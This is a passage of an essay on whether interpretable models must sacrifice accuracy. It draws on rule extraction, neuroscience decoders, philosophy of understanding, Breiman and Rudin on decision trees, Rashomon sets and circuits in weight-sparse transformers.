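The extraction results also concern worst cases. If a problem is NP-hard, any fast method will probably fail on some datasets, but those may look nothing like the data psychologists collect. Reichman and colleagues claim only that extraction is intractable in some cases, and they note that some common models of choice are easy to fit.

One such model is exponential discounting, in which a reward loses a fixed proportion of its value for each year of delay. Suppose someone prefers $80 now to $100 in a year, but $100 in a year to $70 now. A year's delay must then multiply a reward's value by between 0.7 and 0.8, and further choices can narrow the range. The usual bandit model is also quick to fit because it has only two parameters. The car buyer's rule is harder because it involves many attributes, each of which may or may not matter.

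Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that researchers can translate some hard circuit problems into a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle reasonably well in practice.

Small problems may be manageable even if the worst case is hard. A psychologist studying choices that involve 30 attributes can run the full search in 18 minutes. The psychologist may also accept a rule that fits most of the choices, and will often have to, because people's choices are partly random.

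Randomness makes prediction harder too. If no set of weights fits every decision, the linear programme described above has no solution, and finding the real-valued weights that make the fewest errors is NP-hard. Researchers usually avoid this problem by fitting a logistic regression, which is quick to compute and minimises the negative log-likelihood instead of the number of errors. A similar change of goal may make it feasible to find a useful interpretable model even when finding the best one is intractable.

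NP-hardness is still a reason to expect difficulty with large problems, because no one knows whether NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time (the P versus NP question). It is no longer a good reason to expect exponential running times, because that expectation usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted.

A researcher who has an accurate network can also choose which inputs to test, whereas the standard theory of proper learning assumes a random sample. Suppose a network reproduces the car buyer's rule exactly for 30 attributes. The researcher starts with a car that has none of them and adds one at a time until the network predicts a purchase. The car now has exactly the required number of relevant attributes, so removing an attribute reverses the prediction if it is relevant and changes nothing if it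 isn't. The researcher then tests each attribute not yet added by substituting it for the last one added. This recovers the whole rule in about 60 predictions, compared with a search through a billion subsets.

Reichman and colleagues recommend this approach, called active learning, as one way to obtain interpretable models. They cite Dana Angluin's classic algorithm, which efficiently identifies a finite automaton (a simple machine with a limited number of internal states) by choosing what to ask about it. The approach is less reliable if the network is accurate only on cars like those in its training data. Such a network may be wrong about a car with just one of the 30 attributes, and the researcher would then extract a rule that the buyer does not follow.

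## Whether understanding requires simplification

Even if a researcher gets past these computational barriers and extracts the exact rule that part of a person's brain follows, the rule might have thousands of terms. The model would then be true but too complex for anyone to reason with. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding such a system requires people to simplify it, and therefore to get some of it wrong.

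This difficulty is usually called Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, a Stanford business professor who published a book on simulating firms in 1963. John Dutton and William Starbuck stated the paradox in 1971, which is that the more complete a model of a complex system is, the harder it is to understand. A map at a scale of one to one would leave nothing out, but it would be useless for finding the way. The London Underground map distorts the city's geography, which makes it easier for passengers to use.

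The paradox concerns completeness, which is different from accuracy. Replacing a bad assumption with a better one can sometimes improve a model's predictions without making the model longer. To show that understanding conflicts with accuracy, a philosopher has to show that accurate models of some particular system must be complicated.

### Decoding movement and vision

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that this is true of two parts of the brain. She uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's test of whether a model is interpretable, which is that scientists should be able to tell roughly what it implies in a given situation without doing the exact calculation. An oracle that predicted every observation correctly but gave no hint of how would fail this test.

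The first case is the motor cortex, which helps control movement. Engineers record the activity of its neurons, and a program called a decoder turns that activity into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. An early decoder, the population vector algorithm of 1986, assumes that each neuron fires most when the person intends to move in one preferred direction. It adds up the preferred directions, weighting each by how strongly its neuron is firing. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires three times as strongly as one that prefers "left", and no others fire, the predicted movement is about 18 degrees to the left of straight down. It is easy to see that more firing from the "left" neuron would turn the movement further left.

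The algorithm assumes that a neuron's firing falls off as a cosine as the movement turns away from its preferred direction, and that preferred directions are evenly spread. Both assumptions are false, yet researchers used such simple decoders for nearly three decades. A later decoder, the Kalman filter, reduced noise by combining each reading with a prediction of the movement's path, but it still assumed a linear relationship between firing and movement. A group led by the neuroscientist Krishna Shenoy later trained a recurrent network that let users reach targets faster than the Kalman filter did. The network makes no explicit assumptions about what the neurons represent, and its builders cannot say even roughly how a change in firing will change the movement.

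Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in vision. Early models of neurons in the retina and the primary visual cortex add up the light falling on some parts of a neuron's patch of the visual field, subtract the light falling on others, and convert the result into a firing rate. They predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail on photographs and films. Later models added inhibition between neurons but still fell short on natural images. Convolutional networks, which are widely used in computer vision, do much better. One trained on responses to white noise, which looks like television static, even made fairly good predictions for natural scenes.

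The older models are easier to reason with because they make explicit assumptions about what neurons encode, their outputs are roughly proportional to their inputs, and scientists can write down their equations and sketch circuits that would compute them. They also suggest why the brain might work this way. For example, adding and subtracting light as the early models describe may represent visual information efficiently. The networks predict how a neuron will respond, but they don't give scientists the information they need to ask why it computes this function and not another.

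Chirimuuta argues that better tools for analysing networks could make them easier to interpret, but they would remain harder to interpret than the older models. Even if scientists could write down the equation a network had learned, she says, it would be nonlinear and have far more terms than those models. She therefore expects the trade-off to be permanent in this branch of neuroscience, and to appear wherever a system is complicated and scientists want predictions that hold outside the laboratory. She accepts that it isn't universal, since some models in other sciences are both accurate and easy to understand.

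Chirimuuta concludes that understanding does not require true models, a position philosophers call non-factive. On this view, simplification and deliberate distortion help people make sense of a system that is too complicated to grasp as it is.

Her cases show that a false model can be useful for understanding, but not how much its false parts contribute. The population vector algorithm works because many neurons fire more for some directions than for others. Someone who thinks understanding requires truth could say that scientists learn from this true part and merely tolerate the false assumption of cosine tuning.

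### Understanding a model and understanding the brain

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that an accurate model may be harder to understand than a simple one, but deny that scientists must therefore understand the brain less well. Scientists want to understand a phenomenon, such as vision, and a model is only a means of doing so. A difficult model may take more effort but help them understand vision better than an easy one could.

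Crook and Kästner separate two reasons why a network is opaque. Training produces the network automatically, so its builders don't receive an explanation of how it works. And if they obtain one by analysing the network, it may be too complicated to follow. Crook and Kästner regard the first problem as a practical one that better analysis might solve. They answer the second with an example of two imaginary scientists, Bob and Alice, who are predicting a quantity that depends on five factors.

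Bob adds two predictors in his head and never makes a mistake. Alice's model has all five predictors, with weights of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on the first four, but she always forgets the fifth and sometimes mixes up the weights. Suppose the fifth weight is also 0.2, the five-predictor model is correct, and the predictors are independent, each with a variance of 1. Bob's mean squared error is then 0.62, and Alice's is 0.04. If she also swaps the weights 0.8 and 0.7 every time, her error rises only to 0.06. Although Bob understands his model perfectly and Alice only partly understands hers, Crook and Kästner say Alice understands the phenomenon better.

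The example counts against the idea that people must understand a model completely to learn from it. It is less helpful for opaque networks, because Alice knows roughly what her weights are and can see that raising the third factor raises the outcome. The builders of the movement decoder know nothing comparable about its weights. Alice also only predicts better, and Chirimuuta denies that better predictions are enough for better understanding. Crook and Kästner define understanding more broadly, to also include the ability to answer many questions about a phenomenon and to intervene in it. They say that whether complex models provide this is an empirical question.

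They also argue that scientists rarely understand anything through a single model. In one study they describe, researchers trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory, some with a mechanism that briefly changes the strength of connections and some without. Both kinds worked despite distractions, but the networks with the mechanism worked better after losing connections, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex. The researchers didn't have to read the networks' weights to get this result, which supports a hypothesis about how the brain holds memories.

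The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Chirimuuta compares models, and Crook and Kästner agree with her that the accurate ones are harder to understand. Her argument also concerns networks used only to find the function relating stimuli or movements to neural activity, whereas the memory networks are meant to resemble the brain's own mechanisms. Crook and Kästner think their reply covers both uses.

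Chirimuuta does disagree with Crook and Kästner about what follows for neuroscience. She says that progress in prediction will not bring progress in understanding the brain. Her argument depends on the premise that scientists gain understanding only from models they can reason with directly. Crook and Kästner's argument depends on the premise that scientists can learn enough from a difficult model, or from experiments on it, to improve what they know about the brain. The memory study suggests that they sometimes can. Scientists can also still use the population vector algorithm after they acquire a network, so a new opaque model need not reduce anyone's understanding. Chirimuuta's trade-off is therefore convincing for individual models of these brain areas, but it doesn't establish a limit on what neuroscientists can understand.

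### The link between model and world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that understanding is limited by weak evidence that a model's workings correspond to anything in the world, rather than by the model's opacity. Crook and Kästner note that she calls this problem "link uncertainty". It can also affect interpretable models. Genkin and Engel's landscapes were easy to read, but some of their hills and valleys were products of noise.

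Recent work on AI in science gives Sullivan some support. Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on the results. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* reports that the network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to report the gravitational forces, the forces made no sense, and different subsets of the data yielded different laws.

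Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, use this result to criticise the hope that scientists can make discoveries by looking inside predictive networks. They point out that such work interprets the model, which may never have learned the mechanism that produced the data. They cite a similar problem in biology, where the internal workings of some networks trained on single cells reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. Even perfect tools for reading these networks would not show a scientist how the genes regulate each other. Posner and colleagues want researchers to build models around reusable mechanisms from the start.

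Sullivan is right that a scientist needs evidence for the link between a model and what it models, but opacity is still a problem when that evidence exists. Even if experiments somehow established that a network computes exactly the same function as a neuron in the visual cortex, a scientist who couldn't describe the function still couldn't say why the neuron computes it. Opacity also makes the link harder to test, because a researcher has to know what to look for in the brain.

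### Putting a price on complexity

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) offer a way to express the choice between simple and accurate models as a formula. They define understanding as having a mental model that captures the relations between a subject's parts well enough to predict and compress data about it. Prediction allows compression because we don't need to store what we can predict. Someone who notices that a long string of letters alternates between A and B can replace it with the instruction "repeat AB".

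Let L(M) be the number of bits needed to write down a model M, and L(D|M) the number needed to record the data D once the model is available. The second quantity measures how much the model leaves unexplained. It is the total negative log-likelihood, with logarithms to base 2. According to Queloz and Beckmann, people who seek understanding are trying to minimise

L(D|M) + λL(M)

The factor λ sets the penalty on a model's length. The higher λ is, the more a longer model must improve prediction to be preferred over a shorter one. Ideally D would be future data, but people have to learn from past data, so the penalty also helps to prevent overfitting.

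Suppose a psychologist has 10,000 choices from a two-button task. Recording them without a model takes 10,000 bits, one per choice. A cognitive model takes 100 bits to write down and leaves 0.90 bits per choice unexplained, while a network takes 2,100 bits and leaves 0.75.

| | Cognitive model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the model, L(M) | 100 | 2,100 |
| Unexplained data, L(D\|M) | 9,000 | 7,500 |
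| Total with λ = 1 | 9,100 | 9,600 |
| Total with λ = 0.5 | 9,050 | 8,550 |

The psychologist should choose the cognitive model if λ = 1 and the network if λ = 0.5. The two tie at λ = 0.75, where the weighted penalty for the network's extra 2,000 bits of length equals the 1,500 bits it saves on the data.

Queloz and Beckmann think people strongly prefer simplicity partly because memory is limited and partly for social reasons. An expert has to demonstrate understanding quickly to be trusted, and a teacher has to pass it on in a few lessons. A network trained only for prediction is under no such pressure, so they expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which is accurate but too complicated to communicate.

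Their account also explains why simplicity and accuracy sometimes improve together. The two trade off only when a subject has no short description that predicts it well. For example, Tycho Brahe catalogued where the planets had been, and Johannes Kepler replaced the catalogue with three laws that could also predict where they would be. Isaac Newton's laws covered moons, comets and tides as well.

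Compression alone isn't enough for understanding. A stenographer could shorten Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating its common words without learning anything about the planets. Queloz and Beckmann say the stenographer has captured patterns in the notation, while Kepler captured patterns in the sky. This is close to Sullivan's concern, because we can't tell from the number of bits saved which kind of pattern a model has found.

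The formula also represents the limits of a human reader poorly. If the psychologist collects 20,000 choices and both models predict as well as before, the network saves 3,000 bits on the data, and the formula selects it even with λ = 1. With enough data, the formula selects the network at any fixed λ, although the network is no easier to follow. To keep choosing a model that people can understand, the psychologist would have to raise λ as the data accumulate or set a maximum length. The formula also selects a single model, whereas Crook and Kästner would let the psychologist keep both and learn from each.

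### Chomsky and Norvig

The linguist Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, had a well-known dispute in 2011 about what counts as success in science. At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about probabilistic models of language, which use large amounts of text to learn what words tend to occur together. Chomsky answered that their supporters counted "approximating unanalyzed data" as success, a notion he said was new in the history of science. In the transcript on the linguistics blog Language Log, he compares this to studying how bees communicate by videotaping swarms and analysing the tapes statistically, instead of running intricate experiments as bee scientists do.

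In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig read Chomsky as distinguishing science's aim of "providing insight" from "accurately modeling the world", and replied that science has always done both. Engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. Nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them one at a time, but researchers can learn from where a model succeeds and fails.

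Norvig gives the example of the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a collection of a trillion words, CIE is almost three times as common as CEI, in words such as "science" and "society". The full rule is right about 75% of the time, compared with 79% for "I before E" alone. A table of the frequency of every four-letter sequence could be far more accurate than either, but Norvig concedes that it would offer no concise insight into how spelling works. That would require a model that included sounds, syllables and the languages that words come from.

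His other example is easier to analyse because it involves no loss of accuracy. When the justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other. The number of handshakes among n justices is n(n − 1)/2, and a table can also list the answers for 0 to 9 justices. The formula and the table agree in every case the table covers. If Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 handshakes, but the table would have no entry. The formula also contains the reason for the answer, since each of n people shakes n − 1 hands, and n(n − 1) counts every handshake twice.

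The handshake example supports Chomsky's distinction, because two equally accurate models can differ in insight. But Norvig also had evidence that an accurate statistical model can teach linguists something. In 1957 Chomsky wrote that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although no English speaker had encountered either sentence. He used the pair to argue against statistical models of grammar. In 2001 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple model on newspaper text and found that it rated the first sentence 200,000 times more probable. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books published before 1955, and the ratio was still about 10,000. These tests of the models' behaviour showed that word statistics contain more information about grammar than Chomsky had supposed.

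Norvig and Chomsky also had different expectations about the world. The Kurzweil Library's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the fight for the future of AI* (2011) quotes Norvig's belief that "nature's black box cannot necessarily be described by a simple model". If that is true of language, a linguist who accepts only simple principles will never have an accurate theory of it. Chomsky's remark that statistical models had produced "a lot of failures" now looks badly dated, since networks trained to predict text write fluently in many languages. But his complaint about insight is separate, and the fluency of these networks doesn't answer it.

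### Foundation models of the brain

Neuroscientists are now having a similar argument about foundation models, which are large networks trained on vast datasets and adaptable to many purposes. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving as they train on more brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building one in 2026. In November, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body.

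The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* calls for shared global archives of neural data to train large models that would help scientists understand the brain. In Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, the Stanford researcher Dan Yamins discusses how such models could revolutionise neuroscience. His colleague Andreas Tolias helped build one for the mouse visual cortex, using brain activity recorded while mice watched action films. It can predict how neurons would respond to images the mice never saw. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) argues that a model of human brain responses to sights and sounds would let researchers test theories without human subjects. Such simulated experiments are only as trustworthy as the model's predictions for conditions unlike those in its training data.

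Other researchers think prediction is only a first step. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, expects the training methods behind language models to transform neuroscience. But The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026) adds the condition that scientists must better understand the mechanisms inside the models. In The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Mariya Toneva similarly proposes studying language models as biologists study fruit flies. Researchers would find the models' internal mechanisms, disturb those mechanisms and test which ones matter for the models' resemblance to the brain. This approach is close to Crook and Kästner's position but adds Sullivan's demand for evidence.

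The doubters' concern is closer to Chirimuuta's. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* questions whether anyone will find a description of these models as easy to think with as Newton's laws, which its author could use to explain to a nephew why he spins faster on a chair with his arms pulled in. The Transmitter's essay on neuroscience without understanding concedes that the public may not mind, since few patients will ask for a theory if predictions lead to drugs that reach the brain or stimulation that suppresses seizures. It argues for seeking one anyway, because good explanations apply beyond the problem they came from. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that some visual neurons respond to edges at particular angles, which gave scientists ideas about other senses and inspired the convolutional networks that now predict those neurons' responses.

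The question about the body would remain even if scientists could easily interpret a foundation model. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* points out that the brain receives information only through the sense organs and acts mainly through muscles, so the body's mechanics help determine what the brain does. A model trained only on recordings of neurons might predict their activity well and still leave out part of why they fire as they do.

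## What interpretability costs in machine learning

Psychologists and neuroscientists want a model to match something in a person's head, but many engineers don't. A bank that wants to know which borrowers will default needs accurate answers, and it may need a model its staff can follow, but it doesn't need the model to reason as a loan officer would. Choosing a model that staff can follow can mean giving up some task performance. This loss is close to zero for many tables of data, but it is large for language models, because the most readable ones so far need at least a hundred times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability.

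### Trees and forests

The best-known statement of the conflict comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that simple functions "do not make the most accurate predictors". He had formed this view partly by working with decision trees. He once grew a tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and explained it to the state's judges. One of its questions separated out District N, where cases took longer, and Breiman overheard a judge say this confirmed that people there were dragging their feet.

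Breiman got better predictions from a random forest than from a single tree. A forest contains perhaps 100 trees and outputs their most common answer. The trees differ because the program considers only a few randomly chosen variables each time it adds a question to a tree. Nobody can easily follow how 100 trees together produce an answer. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

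He compared the two on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. Five of them give the range:

| What the model classifies | Errors, single tree | Errors, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes cases | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman still wanted scientists to learn from their models. He wrote that the goal was "not interpretability, but accurate information", and he thought they should find the most accurate model and then experiment on it, for example by scrambling one variable to see how much less accurate its predictions become.

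The single trees in this comparison came from CART, a program that Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. CART picks its questions one at a time by a rule of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025), a computer scientist at Duke University, objects that Breiman treated CART's performance as if it were that of decision trees in general. CART might have missed an accurate small tree. Rudin doesn't blame Breiman, since no computer in 1984 could have done the search. Programs can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

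### A list of three rules

Rudin (2018) had already called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and her article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, became a standard reference for the view that they need not. She limits the claim mostly to tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. On such data, she says, deep networks and random forests often do no better than much simpler models.

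Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use in decisions about bail and parole. It estimates how likely a person is to be arrested after release, and its calculation requires more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS produced this alternative from data on Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
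- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of COMPAS's 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of its forms will contain at least one error.

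COMPAS is a weak baseline, however. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published the formula. The comparison therefore shows that three rules can match an expensive secret product, but not that they can match the best machine learning. For evidence on that second point, Rudin relies on other studies of repeat offending, which found standard opaque methods and interpretable ones about equally accurate.

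CORELS finds its lists by minimising a score:

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

This has the same form as Queloz and Beckmann's formula for understanding, with a penalty λ on the size of the model. Suppose λ is 0.01, a three-rule list misclassifies 35% of people and a ten-rule list misclassifies 33%. Their scores are 0.38 and 0.43, and lower is better, so the program selects the shorter list. An extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in the worst case, like the extraction problems that Reichman and colleagues describe, but CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

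Interpretability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project that used messy records dating back to the 1890s to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, including manhole fires and explosions. On fixed data, the algorithms the team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the simple models, noticing what looked wrong, and correcting the data or their assumptions about it. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit.

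### Many equally good models

Rudin's explanation for these results starts from an observation by Breiman. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of these equations will usually fit within 1% of the best one. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime tell very different stories.

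The Rashomon set is the collection of models that do almost as well as the best:

R(ε) = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

F is the family of models under consideration, such as all decision trees with up to seven levels. L is the loss, for example the share of cases a model gets wrong, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. ε is the extra loss a researcher will tolerate. If the best tree misclassifies 30% of people and ε is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 31%.

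A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. For example, a medical risk score might have best weights of 1.93, −0.94 and 0.06 for three symptoms. If the loss barely changes when each weight moves by up to 0.1, the set also contains the weights 2, −1 and 0, which drop the third symptom and let a doctor add up the score without a calculator. If the loss rises sharply once any weight moves by more than 0.01, those round numbers lie outside the set, and the doctor has to calculate with decimals.

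Similarly, a wide enough band around a slightly wavy line may contain a straight one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes this by showing that, under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that simpler accurate models exist. Researchers might therefore learn that a simple model is worth looking for before they have found one.

The main assumption is that simple models can come close to complicated ones. This fails for decision trees when the rule to be learned outputs yes if an even number of ten attributes is present. A tree can compute this rule perfectly by testing all ten attributes in any of 3.6 million orders, so there are millions of perfect trees. But if all combinations of attributes are equally common, any tree that leaves one out does no better than guessing. The set of perfect trees is enormous only because it contains the same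 rule written in many ways, and none of those trees is small. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this by also counting distinct patterns of predictions, which would treat those millions of trees as one.

### Why noisy data favour simple models

Semenova, Rudin and colleagues also argue that Rashomon sets tend to be large in fields such as medicine and criminal justice because the outcomes are noisy. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested within two years depends partly on chance events missing from the data, such as finding a job.

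Suppose a complicated model is wrong on 5% of cases and a simple one on 8%. If each recorded outcome is then flipped with probability ρ, a model's error rate changes from e to e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ, because some of its correct answers now count as errors and some of its errors now count as correct.

| Share of outcomes flipped | Errors, complicated model | Errors, simple model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
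| 0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 3.0 points |
| 20% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 1.8 points |
| 40% | 41.0% | 41.6% | 0.6 points |

Randomly flipping a fraction ρ of the outcomes multiplies every gap in error between models by 1 − 2ρ. If a researcher accepts any model within two percentage points of the best model's error, the simple model is outside this Rashomon set when the data are clean and inside it when 20% of the outcomes are flipped.

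Noise also makes it harder to tell which model is better. When a model is wrong with probability e, the variance of its error on a single case is e(1 − e). For the complicated model, this variance rises from 0.048 to 0.177 when 20% of the outcomes are flipped. In a test on 1,000 people, the standard error of its measured error rate almost doubles, from 0.7 to 1.3 points, which is large compared with the remaining gap of 1.8 points between the models.

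Semenova and colleagues describe how noise in data leads analysts to simpler models. Noise increases the variance, so complicated models do worse on new data than on the data used to fit them. An analyst notices this through cross-validation and switches to a simpler family of models. A larger share of the models in that family are close to the best, since each extra level of a decision tree adds many more bad trees than good ones. When a family has many good models, an even simpler one may be among them.

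They checked parts of this path on real data. When they added noise to four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees. On 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the model family became more complex. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on such experiments, without tight mathematical bounds.

The middle of the path involves the same tradeoff between bias and variance as the memory-test example, so simplicity again helps less as the data grow. In Semenova and colleagues' bound on overfitting, the contribution of noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

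What the noise means for the comparison also depends on its source. If the flipped outcomes are clerical mistakes, the complicated model is still right about what really happened three points more often, and the noise only hides this advantage. If the randomness is in the world, the recorded outcomes are what really happened, so there is no hidden advantage. Predictions about people usually involve both kinds of noise.

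Rudin concludes that accuracy and simplicity generally don't conflict when the Rashomon set is large. She divides machine learning into noisy problems, where simple models do about as well as any, and problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in photographs. A photograph determines whether the correct label is "chair", so better models can approach perfect accuracy, and large neural networks dominate.

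Breiman's own results fit this division fairly well. The forest barely improved on the single tree for diabetes and was still wrong about a quarter of the time, but it cut errors by roughly two thirds or more for letters and digits. The glass data are an exception, because the forest improved greatly on the single tree but still made many errors. The dataset has only 214 samples across six types of glass, so much of the single tree's error probably came from estimation variance, which a forest reduces by averaging many trees.

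Rudin also counts language among the problems with little noise, but predicting the next word is noisy, since dozens of words could follow "she opened the". Language models can still make use of complexity because they train on enough text to learn slight regularities despite the randomness.

A simple model can predict well without explaining how the data arose. Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against inferring nature's mechanism from a fitted equation. He gave three hypothetical five-variable equations that fit about equally well. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so each equation would lead to a different conclusion about which variables matter. A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find a readable model but less likely that the model found is the true one. Rudin accepts this point and recommends studying causes by other methods. A psychologist whose three-rule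 list predicts people's choices well would likewise need separate evidence that people use those rules.

### Comparisons across many datasets

The simple models in these debates are often more capable than the straight-line equations of Breiman's day. A generalised additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

score = baseline + f1(age) + f2(prior arrests) + …

The curve for age could fall steeply until 40 and then flatten, which Rudin considers more realistic for repeat offending than a straight line. Suppose the baseline is −1, being 22 adds 0.8 and having four prior arrests adds 0.9. The total is 0.7, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 0.67. Anyone can look at the curves and see how much age and prior arrests each added to the total.

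Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. Their search for good settings for every model took 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

Even if there is "no strict trade-off" between interpretability and accuracy, an opaque model can still be more accurate on a particular dataset. A purely additive model can't represent two causes that only work together. If neither of two drugs is dangerous alone but the combination is, an additive model that predicts each drug's separate effect correctly must also predict that the combination is safe. Some versions fix this by adding curves for a few pairs of variables, but each added pair makes the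 model harder to read.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran a larger comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They did not include opaque models, so their results concern which interpretable model to choose. When the task was to predict a quantity, two of the more flexible methods usually did best. These were explainable boosting machines, which are a form of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, no method was reliably best.

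The lead of the flexible methods suggests that there is still some tradeoff between readability and accuracy among interpretable models. A plain linear equation is the easiest to follow, but on many datasets it predicts less well than a set of curves. Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". For tables of data, then, the main drawbacks of insisting on a readable model may be the extra computing time and the effort of building it.

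In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on credit, and then to explain it. The organisers assumed that an interpretable model would be less accurate. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that the interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on the contest's data.

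Photographs are harder, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin describes networks that identify birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the similarities to reach its answer, and it is about as accurate as the ordinary network it was built from. A birdwatcher can see which parts the network matched, but not why it rates two heads as similar, because an ordinary deep network still computes the features behind each match. The loss of accuracy is small partly because only the last step is made interpretable.

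### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) also tried to make a language model's internal workings readable. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some of its layers contain neurons, and others contain attention heads, which bring information forward from earlier tokens. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to many others. One suspected reason these models are hard to read is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons that also help represent other concepts.

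Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights held at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. When each neuron has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept across many neurons, so training favors giving each concept its own place.

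They then wrote 20 simple tasks that each have two possible answers. In one, the model must close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86. The program disabled everything outside the circuit by fixing each part's activity at its average.

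The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron activates on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to where the quotation has to close. The model then produces the matching mark.

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, disabling only the circuit, and the model did much worse at the task. This check matters because a circuit might be sufficient for a task without being what the model normally uses.

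Predicting something new is a more demanding test of an explanation. Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. But the average shrinks as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and among 100 tokens, only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did, even with all its parts intact. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. As with Simon's overloaded bridge, the researchers pushed the system until it failed, but they knew from the circuit what would make it fail.

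Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In the bracket circuit, six important channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find for someone who didn't already know the task. In circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts are still spread over several parts that also do other things.

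### What sparsity costs

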